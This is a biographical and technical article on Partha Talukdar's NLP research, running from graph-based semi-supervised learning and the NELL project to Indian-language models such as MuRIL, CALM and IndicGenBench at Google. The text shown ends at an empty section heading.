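# Partha Talukdar: from knowledge graphs to Indian-language AI at Google

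## Education and doctoral work on learning from few examples, 1999 to 2011

Partha Pratim Talukdar is an Indian computer scientist who works on natural language processing (NLP), which includes translation, question answering and speech recognition. He has led language research at Google in Bangalore since 2020, and previously taught at the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) in the same city. His doctoral research at the University of Pennsylvania examined how a program can learn the names of thousands of companies, places or animals when a person has supplied only a few.

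Many NLP programs learn from labelled data, which consists of examples that someone has annotated with the right answer, such as a news story with every company name marked. Labelled data is expensive to make, while plain text is abundant. Semi-supervised learning trains a program on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. It can be used to fill a knowledge graph, a store of facts in which the nodes are things, such as people or cities, and the links between them are relations, such as "born in" or "works at". Knowing that Rolex is a watchmaker, for example, helps a program add facts about Rolex to the graph.

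### From Pilani to Pennsylvania

Talukdar studied computer science at the Birla Institute of Technology and Science (BITS) in Pilani from 1999 to 2003. He was working on computer networks when IISc gave him a summer fellowship in his third year. According to his March 2023 curriculum vitae, the fellowship went to 25 students across India. He traced his interest in language to that summer, around 2002, on the podcast ACM Bytecast (2024).

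From July 2003 to June 2004, Talukdar worked at Hewlett-Packard's Indian laboratory on text-to-speech systems, which read written text aloud. The papers from this work, most of them written with Kalika Bali and A. G. Ramakrishnan, deal with turning raw text into speakable words, predicting how long each sound should last, and building a lexicon of compound words, all for Hindi. Another paper deals with recording speech databases for Indian languages efficiently.

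In 2004 he moved to Pennsylvania, where Fernando Pereira, Zack Ives and Mark Liberman supervised his doctorate. For five months in 2006 he built statistical tools for resource-poor languages at the Linguistic Data Consortium in Philadelphia. He left that subject soon afterwards and worked on it again at Google from 2020. Three internships at Google in California (2005, 2006 and 2008) were closer to his thesis. He spent the first on extracting names from text and the last on extracting information from the web with very little human labelling.

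### Growing a list from a few names

The first method in the thesis learns the phrases that surround known names and uses them to find new ones. Talukdar, Brants and colleagues described it in *A Context Pattern Induction Method for Named Entity Extraction* (2006). They searched a very large body of news for every occurrence of the names on a "seed" list, kept the few words on either side, and replaced the name with an empty slot. From each snippet, their program picked the word that is rarest in the news as a whole, and the words it picked most often became triggers, the likely starting points of useful phrases. It then merged all snippets beginning with the same trigger into a compact pattern and pruned the improbable branches. A pattern such as "analyst at ___ and" picks out organisations in new text that were not on the seed list. When the researchers had seeds for several classes, they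 discarded any pattern that matched even one seed of the wrong class.

In a small test on watch brands, the authors supplied 17 seed names, including Longines and Patek Philippe, and kept only patterns containing the word "watch". The program returned 42 entries, seven of which were seeds, and 85.7% were correct. The new entries included Seiko, Omega and Breitling, but also "Super Bowl", "DVD" and "NFL", presumably because "watch" is also used as a verb with those words.

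For larger classes, the lists grew from 1,597 to 33,369 organisations and from 3,616 to 86,265 people. In hand-checked samples of 100, 85% of the organisations and 88% of the people were correct. The list of places grew from 379 to 3,001 names, of which about 70% were right. The extended lists still helped a conventional name-tagging program. With roughly 9,000 words of training text, they raised the tagger's accuracy score on one test set from 68.2 to 72.8. With about 200,000 words, the gain shrank to 1.3 points, and the original seed lists made the tagger worse (84.5 against 89.7 with no list). Those seeds came from the training text itself, and the tagger came to rely on them completely.

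Talukdar writes in his thesis, *Graph-Based Weakly-Supervised Methods for Information Extraction & Integration* (2010), that pattern methods tend to have high precision (most of what they return is right) but low recall (they miss much of what is there). In the rest of his work on extraction, he used graphs to try to raise recall without giving up too much precision.

### Label propagation, step by step

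These graphs are simpler than a knowledge graph. Each node is a name or a class, and each link has only a weight, a number that measures how strongly the two nodes belong together. Label propagation spreads labels from the few nodes whose labels are known to the nodes linked to them.

Take a company that nobody has classified. A link of weight 3 joins it to a known watchmaker, whose watchmaker score is 1, and a link of weight 1 joins it to a known carmaker, whose watchmaker score is 0. The company takes the weighted average of its neighbours:

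(3 × 1 + 1 × 0) ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.75

Its carmaker score, calculated the same way, is 0.25. A second unknown company linked only to the first also ends up at 0.75. The program repeats the averaging over the whole graph until the scores stop changing, so a label can reach nodes many links away from any seed.

The score of 0.75 also minimises a sum over all the links, in which each link contributes its weight times the squared difference between the scores at its two ends. If the unknown company has score *s*, the sum is 3(1 − *s*)² + 1(*s* − 0)², which is lowest at *s* = 0.75. A quantity that an algorithm minimises is called its objective. The version of label propagation that Zhu and colleagues published in 2003 minimises this sum while holding the seeds fixed at their given labels.

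Because the seed labels stay fixed, the method cannot correct a wrong one. It also has no way to represent a lack of information about a node. Some nodes have so many neighbours that a link to them means very little.

Adsorption, an algorithm that Baluja and colleagues had used to recommend YouTube videos, addresses all three difficulties. Imagine a walker who sets out from the node in need of a label and moves at random along the links, favouring the heavy ones. At each node there are three possibilities, whose probabilities add up to one:

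- *inject*: stop, and report the label this node had at the start (possible only at seeds);
- *continue*: move on to a neighbour;
- *abandon*: stop, and report a "dummy" label that stands for ignorance.

A node's final scores are the average of the results that many such walks would give. Suppose the unclassified company above has a continue probability of 0.8 and an abandon probability of 0.2. Its watchmaker score falls to 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, its carmaker score to 0.2, and the remaining 0.2 goes to the dummy label. The abandon probability is highest at unlabelled nodes with many neighbours, because a walk through one of them is likely to lead to an unrelated part of the graph.

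Talukdar, Reisinger and colleagues (2008), in *Weakly-Supervised Acquisition of Labeled Class Instances using Graph Random Walks*, applied Adsorption to web-scale data. They started with 924,000 name-class pairs (such as "Bob Dylan", "musician") that an existing high-precision extractor had taken from more than 100 million English web pages. They then added 74 million much noisier pairs from tables on web pages. The resulting graph had 1.4 million nodes and 75 million links. They picked five classes, gave the program five seeds for each, and had two people judge the 100 top-ranked names per class.

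Among names that the careful extractor had missed, the program's labels were 95% correct for American football players, 91% for scientific journals, 87% for book publishers and 84% for mammals, but only 30% for federal agencies. The program also ranked "modulation schemes", a term from radio engineering, among the classes most similar to federal agencies. Four of the five seeds for federal agencies were acronyms (DOD, NSF, TSA and FEMA), and short acronyms usually stand for several things, which may explain why the labels spread to unrelated names. The starting data for this class was also poor, since only 52% of the careful extractor's own entries were correct.

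Adsorption's precision was 10% lower than that extractor's on average over the five classes, even though the comparison favored Adsorption by setting its 100 top-ranked names against 100 picked at random from the other system. Its advantage was coverage. A second test, on 38 classes from the dictionary database WordNet, used mean reciprocal rank, which scores a name 1 if the program's first guess at its class is right, a half if the second is, a third if the third is, and so on. Over all the test names, the careful extractor averaged 0.16, the web tables 0.15, and Adsorption 0.26 with one seed per class and 0.32 with 25.

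### Modified Adsorption

Adsorption worked, but nobody had analysed why. In *New Regularized Algorithms for Transductive Learning* (2009), Talukdar and Crammer proved that it does not minimise any smooth objective. If it did, a small change in node A's score would affect the equation for node B exactly as much as the same change in B's score would affect the equation for A. In Adsorption the two effects generally differ, because each node divides what it receives by its own total link weight and multiplies it by its own continue probability.

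Their replacement, Modified Adsorption or MAD, starts from an objective and derives the algorithm from it. Write *y* for a node's starting labels, *s* for its final scores, and *r* for a prior that puts the node's abandon probability on the dummy label and zero on everything else. MAD then minimises, summed over all labels,

μ₁ · Σ inject(v) · (s(v) − y(v))² + μ₂ · Σ continue(v) · weight(v,u) · (s(v) − s(u))² + μ₃ · Σ (s(v) − r(v))²

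The first sum runs over the seeds and penalises scores that stray from the given labels, though a wrongly labelled seed can still change its label. The second runs over linked pairs and applies the familiar requirement that neighbours should agree, but now gives less influence to nodes with many neighbours. The third pulls every node towards having no preferred label unless there is evidence for one. The constants μ₁, μ₂ and μ₃ set the weight of each sum.

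MAD still works by repeated averaging and is as easy as Adsorption to run across many machines. The main change is that it uses one shared value for the influence of A on B and of B on A, which removes the asymmetry. Talukdar and Crammer also showed that the procedure always converges when μ₃ is above zero.

Having an explicit objective made it easy to add a fourth term for customer reviews rated from 1 to 4. This term keeps the scores of related ratings close together, so if the program's first guess is 1, its second will be 2 rather than 4. The average error of the second guess fell from 1.21 to 0.96 rating points, and the first guess got no worse.

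The gains in plain accuracy were more modest. In one test, the methods had to sort 4,204 university web pages into course, faculty, project and student pages, with only 48 of them labelled. Measured by the level at which precision and recall are equal, MAD scored 53.7, Adsorption 51.6, ordinary label propagation 41.2, and a standard classifier that ignores unlabelled pages 23.0. Most of the improvement therefore came with Adsorption. These scores are averages across page types, and Adsorption was about ten points better than MAD on faculty pages and twenty points worse on student pages. A rival method, alternating minimisation, scored 51.9 but overtook MAD once more pages had labels. On the product reviews, MAD and Adsorption were about level, both ahead of label propagation.

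Precision on the reviews also depended on the settings. It stayed between 31% and 36% when μ₃, the weight on the pull towards ignorance, was at least as large as μ₂, the weight on agreement between neighbours. When μ₂ was larger, precision fell to 25%, the same as guessing among four equally common ratings.

### Which graphs suit the method

In *Experiments in Graph-based Semi-Supervised Learning Methods for Class-Instance Acquisition*, Talukdar and Pereira (2010) compared label propagation, Adsorption and MAD more fully, using three public graphs with 2 or 10 seeds per class. Two of the graphs came from Freebase, a collaborative database, and one from the output of TextRunner, a program that extracts statements from web text.

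| Graph | Nodes | Average links per node | Classes | Outcome by mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freebase, smaller | 32,970 | 29.0 | 23 | MAD well ahead |
| Freebase, larger | 301,638 | 7.7 | 192 | MAD with 2 seeds beats the others with 10 |
| TextRunner | 175,818 | 3.0 | 170 | All three close, MAD highest |

Talukdar and Pereira concluded that MAD helps most where nodes have many links. They explained that plain label propagation overfits on dense graphs because it lacks a restraint like MAD's third term. The explanation is reasonable, but it rests on three graphs that also differ in their source and classes, and one of MAD's two inventors ran the comparison. Others could at least check the comparison, since it used public data and the pair promised to release the code.

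Misleading links in a graph limit any algorithm that uses it. In the Freebase graphs, every entry in a table column is linked to that column, so the column of people's names links Bob Dylan as strongly to Isaac Newton as to Johnny Cash. Talukdar and Pereira added more informative links using facts about attributes from YAGO, another knowledge base. Dylan and Cash both have albums, for example, so they share a node that Newton is not linked to. With both 2 and 10 seeds, all three algorithms performed better on a graph combining YAGO and TextRunner than on either source alone.

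Talukdar completed the thesis in April 2010. Its other half describes Q, a system that lets non-experts search by keyword, get answers that combine several databases, and mark answers as good or bad to improve later ones. He had already joined Microsoft Research's Search Labs in California, where he spent a year on machine learning for structured data, including using images to classify products. In 2011 he left for Carnegie Mellon and its web-reading project, NELL.

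At Pennsylvania, Talukdar wrote the core of *Junto*, a free toolkit that implements the graph methods Adsorption and MAD. It had more than 680 downloads by February 2014. In 2012 he and Amarnag Subramanya of Google taught *A Tutorial on Graph-based Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms for NLP* at the field's main conference, and in 2014 they published a book, *Graph-based Semi-Supervised Learning*.

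## NELL at Carnegie Mellon, then the Indian Institute of Science and Kenome, 2011 to 2020

In May 2011, Talukdar joined the NELL (Never-Ending Language Learning) project at Carnegie Mellon University as a postdoctoral fellow. NELL was a program that had been extracting facts from web pages around the clock since January 2010. It had much the same aim as his thesis, which was to collect a great many facts from a few examples. Tom Mitchell led the project and supervised Talukdar during his three years there.

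### How NELL worked

In *Never-Ending Learning*, Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues (2015) report that NELL started with an ontology and about a dozen examples of each category and relation in it. The ontology listed categories (such as "sport" and "athlete") and relations between their members (such as "athlete plays sport"). NELL also had 500 million English web pages and could make up to 100,000 Google searches a day. From these, it filled a knowledge graph with candidate facts, which the team called beliefs, such as that tea is served with biscuits. Each belief had a confidence score and a record of its origin.

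Several extractors worked side by side, each using a different kind of evidence. To classify "Pittsburgh" as a city, for example, they could draw on:

- its spelling, since a name ending in "burgh" is often a city;
- the words around it on the stored pages, such as "mayor of";
- the words around it in fresh search results;
- the layout of web pages, such as a list that also contains known cities;
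- pictures from an image search, for categories that have a typical look.

Another component searched the graph for rules. For instance, if an athlete plays for a team and the team plays hockey, the athlete probably plays hockey. NELL could use such rules to add facts that did not appear on any page.

NELL worked in rounds. In the first half of a round, every component proposed additions and deletions, and a program called the Knowledge Integrator set the confidence of each belief. A belief counted as high-confidence if one component gave it a score of at least 0.9 or if several components proposed it independently. In the second half, all the components retrained on the revised graph. NELL completed 886 rounds in its first 58 months, roughly one every two days.

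A complete version of this procedure would have needed to estimate a probability for every possible fact, and tens of millions of phrases produced about 10¹⁷ possible pairings. The team therefore limited each component to a fixed number of new proposals per category or relation in each round.

### How a wrong belief spreads

Because NELL trained on its own output, its mistakes could lead to more mistakes. The blog Moral Machines (2010) reprinted a press report of an early case. NELL had been filling the category "baked goods" accurately with pies, breads and cakes until its phrase classifier added "Internet cookies". The web sentence "I deleted my Internet cookies" then made the words "I deleted my" evidence for a baked good. When NELL processed "I deleted my files", it added "files" to the category, and more errors followed. Researchers use the term semantic drift for this process, in which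 errors produce further errors and a category moves away from its original meaning.

NELL's main defence was a set of more than a million constraints that tied its learning tasks together. Some made categories mutually exclusive, so a beverage could not also be a city. Others placed one category inside another (every beverage is a food) or limited what a relation could connect ("zoo in city" must link a zoo to a city). The different extractors were also supposed to give consistent results for the same phrase.

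Such constraints could have stopped the cookie error at the first step. If the ontology had made baked goods and computer data mutually exclusive, and NELL already had good evidence that Internet cookies were computer data, the Knowledge Integrator would have lowered its confidence in the wrong label. The phrase "I deleted my" would then have gained little or no weight in retraining. Web pages that list breads and pies would also have given the label no support. In 2010, however, the graph apparently didn't contain the information needed to catch the error. Mitchell corrected it by hand and restarted the category. After that, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *NELL*, the team spent a few minutes every two weeks looking for mistakes.

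Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that even a full set of constraints only lets a program check whether its beliefs are consistent with one another. It has no independent way to check whether they are true. If several extractors make the same mistake, their agreement makes the mistake look more certain.

### Size and accuracy

NELL grew throughout its life, although most of its beliefs never reached high confidence.

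| | November 2014 | July 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds completed | 886 | 1,064 |
| Categories | 280 | 293 |
| Relations | 327 | 461 |
| All beliefs | about 89 million | about 117 million |
| High-confidence beliefs | about 2 million | 3.81 million |

To test whether NELL was also improving, the team took ten versions of the graph from between 2010 and 2014, retrained the program on each, and had it extract facts from the same web text. People then marked about 11,000 of the results, across 18 categories and 13 relations, as right or wrong. For the latest version, 85% of the ten most confident new predictions per category or relation were correct. That figure covers only 310 predictions from the top of the ranking, so it cannot be applied to NELL's millions of other beliefs. A second measure, covering the top 1,000 predictions for each category or relation, also rose gradually, and in a later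 test of the same kind it was still rising in November 2016.

Accuracy varied widely between categories. Among the 1,000 most confident predictions, well over 95% were right for rivers and body parts, but well under half were right for machine-learning authors and capital cities. Many of the false machine-learning authors were computer scientists from other fields. The team thought that a neighbouring category, such as authors on human-computer interaction, would have given NELL the counterexamples it needed. In small categories, NELL kept searching after it had found the real members. For example, it proposed "counter earth" as a planet.

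Talukdar told the computing society ACM (2023) that NELL had learned continuously for over a decade "without semantic drift", though in the same interview he dated its run from 2010 to 2018, about eight years. The claim about drift is true in a loose sense, because errors did not overwhelm the system as a whole and its measured accuracy rose as the graph grew. But it is not true of every category. Mitchell and colleagues report that NELL had come to classify phrases ending in "layer", such as "cloud layer", as positions in a sports team with high confidence, and that it had no easy way to detect the mistake. This was the same kind of error as the one with Internet cookies, and it was still there after almost five years.

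People also helped correct NELL, flagging 85,088 wrong beliefs by November 2014, an average of 1,467 a month. Almost a third of the feedback arrived between rounds 100 and 166. NELL's precision was higher at round 166 than in the tests from round 261 to round 731, and the team thought this was probably because of the extra feedback. NELL used the constraints and human corrections together, and the published tests do not separate their effects.

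### Talukdar's part in the project

Talukdar calls himself a "co-architect" of NELL in his curriculum vitae. The program had been running for 16 months when he arrived, so its basic design predated him. The 2015 paper lists him fourth of 25 authors and does not specify what each contributed. There is some indication of his role in its references, where the rule-finding component is attributed partly to 2014 work by Matt Gardner and colleagues. Talukdar co-wrote Gardner's paper that year on drawing inferences from a knowledge graph by random walks.

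On ACM Bytecast, Talukdar presented NELL as an application of semi-supervised learning on graphs. That is fair as a general description, but Mitchell and colleagues do not list label propagation, the subject of Talukdar's thesis, among NELL's components. He continued to develop label propagation separately, and in 2014 he and William Cohen published a way to run it with very large numbers of labels.

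Talukdar's clearest individual contribution from these years was his work on automatically adding dates to the facts in a knowledge graph. A graph that records Bill Clinton as president of the United States, for example, is correct only for 1993 to 2001. Most earlier systems searched individual sentences for dates. In *Coupled Temporal Scoping of Relational Facts*, Talukdar, Wijaya and Mitchell (2012) instead counted how often a fact appeared each year in a large collection of dated text and looked for the points at which the counts changed. For Richard Nixon's presidency, they tracked how mentions of "Nixon" and "president" rose and fell.

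Such counts are a weak guide to when a fact stops being true, because newspapers and books go on mentioning former presidents. The method, called CoTS, therefore dated many facts together, so that a strong signal for one could correct a weak signal for another. It used a few labelled examples and a set of constraints on how the facts could fit in time. One constraint allowed only one president at a time, so Clinton's term had to end when George W. Bush's began, even if mentions of "President Clinton" remained common. Constraints could also connect different relations, such as by requiring Al Gore's vice-presidency to cover the same years as Clinton's presidency.

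In a small test of 62 facts, dating them together worked better than dating each one alone. The facts were the terms of US presidents, vice-presidents and secretaries of state, and the winners of two Academy Awards. These subjects suit the method unusually well because, unlike marriages, for example, each office or prize normally has one holder at a time and a regular timetable.

*CTPs* (Wijaya, Nakashole and Mitchell, 2014), which shared two of CoTS's three authors, objected that people had to write CoTS's constraints by hand, which would be impractical for a large graph. Its own method learned which words appear and disappear around a name when the person's situation changes. For instance, "administration" becomes more common around a new president and "senator" less common. On the same facts, the method found starting dates about as well as CoTS or better, without any constraints. It was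 poor at finding end dates, which the hand-written constraints had supplied in CoTS. Both methods did badly on secretaries of state because few of the books in the collection mentioned them.

This work came out of the NELL project, but the running system still had no method for representing or reasoning about time in 2015, when Mitchell and colleagues listed this among NELL's limitations.

### The Indian Institute of Science

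Talukdar returned to India in July 2014 as an assistant professor at IISc, in what is now its Department of Computational and Data Sciences. He became an associate professor in December 2019. His CV lists eight doctoral students, all of whom started between 2015 and 2018. Much of the group's work continued the earlier research on knowledge graphs, now with neural networks. In 2018, for example, the group used a method called HyTE to return to the problem of facts that are true only at certain times.

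From 2017 to 2019, he also led Indian-centric Never Ending Learning (INELL), an attempt to bring NELL to India. The Defence Research and Development Organisation, the Indian government's military research agency, funded it with 10.7 million rupees. None of the papers in Talukdar's publication list has INELL in its title, so it is hard to tell what the project achieved.

The group's most decorated paper was *Zero-shot Word Sense Disambiguation using Sense Definition Embeddings* (2019), by Sawan Kumar, Sharmistha Jat, Karan Saxena and Talukdar. It was one of five papers, from 1,737 submissions, to receive an Outstanding Paper award at that year's meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Word sense disambiguation is the task of using context to pick the right meaning, or sense, of a word that has several. For example, "tie" means a necktie in "He wore a tie to the event" but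 a level score in "He didn't expect a tie in the match".

Earlier programs usually treated the senses of a word as separate labels and learned from sentences in which a person had marked the correct sense. If no training sentence used "tie" to mean a level score, the program could not choose that sense. Programs also tended to favour the most common sense of a word because it dominated the training examples.

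The group's method, EWISE, replaced the labels with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, a meaning or an entity, so that similar items have similar numbers. EWISE gives the word in its sentence one embedding and each possible sense another, and then picks the sense that matches best. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the principle. Suppose that "tie" in the sentence about the match has the embedding (0.9, 0.2), the level-score sense has (0.8, 0.3) and the necktie sense has (0.1, 0.9). Multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results gives:

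level score: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78

necktie: 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.27

The program picks the "level score" sense. It can do so even if no training sentence used that sense, because the sense's embedding comes from its dictionary definition. EWISE combined three sources: sentences with marked senses, dictionary definitions, and the relations between words in WordNet, such as which words are synonyms or opposites. A new sense therefore needs a definition but no marked sentences, which is what "zero-shot" in the title means.

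Talukdar told ACM that EWISE also performed better overall than the methods available at the time. The advantage did not last long. On ACM Bytecast in 2024, he described the paper as work from before large language models, which now learn the meanings of words in context very well. He thought it was still an open question how such models might use a resource like WordNet.

A second paper, *A Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (2020), by Zhiqing Sun, Shikhar Vashishth, Soumya Sanyal, Talukdar and Yiming Yang, examined whether some striking recent gains in the group's own field came from better methods or from flawed tests. Knowledge graph completion means predicting links missing from a graph. In the usual test, researchers hide a true fact, such as a person's birthplace. The program then scores every possible answer, and the researchers note how high the true one ranks.

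The trouble arises when a neural network gives exactly the same score to the right answer and to many wrong ones, as some did, because the test code then put the right answer first. Suppose the true birthplace ties with 99 wrong places for the top score. The test ranks it first, even though the network has not distinguished among the 100 places. If the test code instead orders the tied answers at random, the right answer's average rank is about 50, and its expected reciprocal rank falls from 1 to about 0.05.

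The authors concluded that this flaw explained the very high results of several published methods, and they recommended breaking ties at random. The argument is easy to check and the rule applies equally to every method, which matters because three of the authors, Vashishth, Sanyal and Talukdar, had published two competing methods for knowledge graphs in the same year.

### Kenome

Talukdar founded Kenome in Bangalore in September 2017, while he was an assistant professor, and became its chief executive. The company was meant to use machine learning, NLP and knowledge graphs to help businesses make sense of unstructured data, such as text documents. His staff profiles, Google Research's *Partha Talukdar* and IISc's *Partha Pratim Talukdar*, both describe him as its founder and mention no partner.

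The public profiles give few details about the business and list no products or customers. Its later status is unclear. Talukdar's March 2023 curriculum vitae still listed his role there as current, but on ACM Bytecast a year later he spoke of having "had a startup in between".

He explained there that he had started it to see whether his research made any difference in practice, learn where it fell short, and use those shortcomings to choose his next research questions. He gave the same reason for moving to Google, where he began work in April 2020 while on leave from IISc. He stopped regular teaching but kept supervising his doctoral students, most of whom were more than halfway through their studies. His connection with the institute later continued through Vaani, a joint project to record speech from across India.

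## Language models for India at Google, 2020 to 2026

At Google, Talukdar returned to low-resource languages, which have little text, speech or labelled data for training. He had worked on them early in his career before moving to other topics in NLP. He became a Senior Staff Research Scientist at Google Research in November 2022 and now leads the Languages team at Google DeepMind India. He moved to DeepMind after April 2024, when ACM Bytecast still introduced him as a member of Google Research India. His Google Research profile still lists his older post, so it may also be out of date in describing him as an associate professor on leave from IISc.

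Google DeepMind says in a job advertisement that its Languages group works on every stage of large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text and can carry out many language tasks. It credits the group with improving the multilingual performance of Gemini, Google's main LLM. The advertisement is promotional and does not mention Talukdar's contribution. His name is on the research papers, usually last, which in this field tends to indicate the senior researcher. Manish Gupta, a senior director at Google DeepMind, usually speaks to the press about the laboratory's language work.

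### The argument about the language gap

Talukdar argued in both of his ACM interviews that language models could worsen inequality between languages. The world has more than 7,000 languages, and he estimated on ACM Bytecast that usable technology exists for a few dozen of them. As AI makes information and opportunities easier to reach for speakers of those languages, speakers of other languages fall further behind.

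He also thinks that language models are the best tool for closing the gap, and he called the two effects a "yin and yang". Building tools for one language at a time is slow and expensive, but a multilingual model can apply what it learns in one language to another, which researchers call cross-lingual transfer. His example in the ACM interview was Assamese, which has more than 15 million speakers but few language tools. He said developers could build a question-answering system for it largely from English training examples, though the quality was not yet good enough to be useful. His argument that models can close the gap therefore depends on how far transfer can make up for missing text, which much of his group's research has studied. The group also works on biases specific to India, through Project Bindi, and on measuring inequality between languages.

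India is his main example. On the podcast he said that the 2011 census recorded more than 1,300 languages, that over 60 of them had more than a million speakers each, and that the constitution officially recognizes 22. He said language technology existed for about ten. He also said that more than 120 languages have at least 100,000 speakers, but this was probably a slip, since his group's paper on MuRIL gives the census figure as 121 languages with more than 10,000 speakers. He sees India as a small-scale version of the global south and hopes that methods that work in India will work elsewhere.

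### MuRIL

An early result was MuRIL (Multilingual Representations for Indian Languages). It belongs to the BERT family, whose models turn text into embeddings that other programs can use to find names or answer questions. At the time, multilingual BERT, which covers about 100 languages, was the usual choice for Indian languages. Khanuja, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *MuRIL*, gave two reasons for multilingual BERT's poor results on these languages. First, they made up a small part of its training text and vocabulary, so it broke their words into many fragments and lost much of the meaning. Second, people in India often type their languages in Latin letters, especially on social media, but multilingual BERT had no training data of that kind.

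The team trained MuRIL on 16 Indian languages and English, using two tasks. In the first, the model predicts words hidden in a passage. In the second, the passage is paired with its English translation or with the same text in Latin letters, and words are hidden in both halves. If the Hindi word for "water" is hidden, the model can infer it from the English half. The second task gives words with the same meaning similar embeddings, whatever the language or script. To get enough pairs, the researchers added the output of Google's translation system and of a transliteration program to smaller existing collections.

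They also repeated the Wikipedia text of the smaller languages so that the larger ones would not swamp them. Each language's text was multiplied by

(size of the largest language ÷ size of this language)^0.7

For example, if the largest language has 100 times as much text as Assamese, the multiplier for Assamese is 100^0.7, or about 25. This reduces the imbalance from 100:1 to about 4:1.

For the main tests, the researchers gave both models labelled examples in English only, then tested them in Indian languages. MuRIL averaged 68.6 over seven tasks, and multilingual BERT averaged 59.1. The largest gain was in recognising names, from 58.0 to 77.6. In one Hindi example, multilingual BERT labelled "Shirdi's Sai Baba" as a place, presumably because Shirdi is a town, while MuRIL correctly identified it as a person.

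On text in Latin letters, MuRIL averaged 48.9 over four tasks, against 21.1. The test favoured MuRIL because the team made it with the same transliteration program that had produced some of MuRIL's training data. People spell Hindi in Latin letters in many ways, so the advantage on real messages may have been smaller.

*IndicXNLI* (2022) later supported the main result. It tested how well models could judge whether one sentence follows from another, and MuRIL did best in the Indian languages. XLM-RoBERTa, another multilingual model, beat it mainly when the test was in English. IndicBERT, which was also trained specifically for Indian languages, did worse than multilingual BERT, so training for Indian languages was not enough by itself to produce a better model.

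### What makes transfer work

Real languages such as Hindi and Tamil differ in script, grammar and vocabulary all at once, so comparing them makes it hard to learn why transfer succeeds. In *When is BERT Multilingual?*, Deshpande, Talukdar and Narasimhan (2022) made altered copies of four real languages, changing features such as the script or the word order, and measured transfer between each original and its copies. Transfer was best where the embeddings of matching words were closely aligned. On one task, the correlation between alignment and transfer was 0.94. They concluded that developers should train for this alignment directly instead of hoping that it will emerge.

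Related languages offer another route because they share many words and parts of words. Patil, Talukdar and Sarawagi (2022) changed how a model's vocabulary is built so that it favours pieces found in both a low-resource language and a larger related one. The model can then apply what it learned about a piece in the larger language to the smaller one. This improved transfer without harming performance in the larger language. Artificially removing all the overlap reduced transfer accuracy by as much as a factor of four.

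Badola, Dave and Talukdar (2023) found that updating a multilingual model with new data in only some languages improves it in those languages and a few close relatives but makes it much worse in the rest. Their remedy changed only a small part of the model and used information about how languages are related. It reduced the average performance loss in the other languages by 78%.

### CALM

CALM (Composition to Augment Language Models) avoids this damage by leaving the original model unchanged. On ACM Bytecast, Talukdar described combining a model that reasons well, but mainly in English, with one that handles Santali, a language of eastern India. The combined model might be able to reason in Santali without retraining either original.

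Bansal, Samanta and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Augmented LLMs*, joined a general model, Google's PaLM 2-S, to a much smaller specialist that they had trained on text from about 1,000 languages. Both models process the same sentence. Each passes it through a series of layers, and every layer produces a list of numbers for each word. CALM takes the specialist's lists at every fourth layer and converts them to the length that the general model uses. A mechanism called cross-attention then compares the general model's list for the current word with the specialist's lists and gives the most relevant ones the most weight. For a three-word sentence, leaving out some detail, the result might be

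new list = general model's list + (0.7 × *a*₁ + 0.2 × *a*₂ + 0.1 × *a*₃)

where *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃ come from the specialist. The general model carries on from the new list. Training changes only the added connections, and for this it needs about 5% of the specialist's language data.

An artificial test shows the principle. The researchers had a small model memorise 25,000 made-up codes, each standing for a number, and joined it to a larger model that could do arithmetic. Given codes for 10, 22 and 24, for example, the task was to add the first two numbers, subtract the third and answer 8. The small model got 0.7% of such problems right, and the larger model got none right. Together they got 84.3% right, although the examples used to train the connections between them covered only a fifth of the codes.

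With real languages the improvements were smaller. CALM translated into English better than the general model alone in 175 of 192 languages. On school mathematics problems, its average over ten low-resource languages was 25.0%, against 22.5% for the general model. Maithili, for instance, rose from 22.8% to 24.8%. Bansal and colleagues also compared CALM with three alternatives:

| Method | Translation into English | Maths, low-resource languages | Maths, high-resource languages |
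|---|---|---|---|
| CALM | 60.5 | 21.4 | 33.1 |
| Retraining the general model on all the language data | 62.1 | 19.8 | 27.1 |
| LoRA, a cheap standard form of retraining | 59.2 | 20.9 | 31.2 |
| CALM with an unspecialised small model | 59.2 | 19.0 | 29.7 |

Full retraining gave the best translations but made the model worse at mathematics, especially in the larger languages. CALM kept that ability with a small fraction of the training. However, it beat LoRA by only half a point on mathematics in low-resource languages, and it requires running two models instead of one. The mathematics test was also limited to languages that already had a translation system, because Google Translate had produced the low-resource versions.

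### IndicGenBench

The tests for MuRIL mostly involved choosing a label or finding an answer in a passage. Chatbots have to write, and few tests existed for writing in Indian languages. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2024), with Talukdar as the last of five authors, built *IndicGenBench* to test such writing in 29 languages and 13 scripts. They took English examples from existing tests of summarisation, translation and question answering, and paid professional translators to put them into the Indian languages. For some tasks, this was the first such test in up to 18 of the languages. The same examples appear in every language, so a difference in scores cannot come from one language having easier questions.

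PaLM 2-L, the best model overall, did much worse in the Indian languages than in English:

| Task | English | Average, Indian languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising an English article | 41.1 | 21.2 | 19.9 |
| Answering from a passage in the same language | 83.7 | 69.3 | 14.4 |
| Answering in English from an English passage | 71.4 | 55.9 | 15.5 |

The paper describes the gap as more than 20 points on all tasks, but its figures for this model put it between 14 and 20. The scores count how many characters or words an answer shares with a reference answer, which makes comparisons across languages rough. GPT-4 scored higher on the third task in the Indian languages (46.0) than in English (37.9), so the scores evidently reflected more than knowledge of the language.

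When PaLM 2-L translated from English, it scored 56.9 in the nine Indian languages with the most text, such as Hindi and Tamil, but only 41.9 in the 13 with the least, such as Santali and Bodo. When it translated into English, the score fell only from 68.2 to 62.6. The model was much better at reading the languages with the least text than at writing them. Even the "higher-resource" languages have little text compared with English. Hindi Wikipedia had about 160,000 articles, while English Wikipedia had more than 6.6 million.

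Venkatesh, Talukdar and Narayanan (2024) also found a gap in a more practical test. In *UGIF-DataSet*, they had models follow English help pages to carry out tasks on a smartphone, such as blocking unknown callers. The models completed 48% of the tasks when users asked in English and 32% when users asked in other languages. Google and OpenAI have since replaced the models in both studies several times, so these scores from around 2023 and 2024 cannot show how large the gap is now.

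### Project Vaani and SMOL

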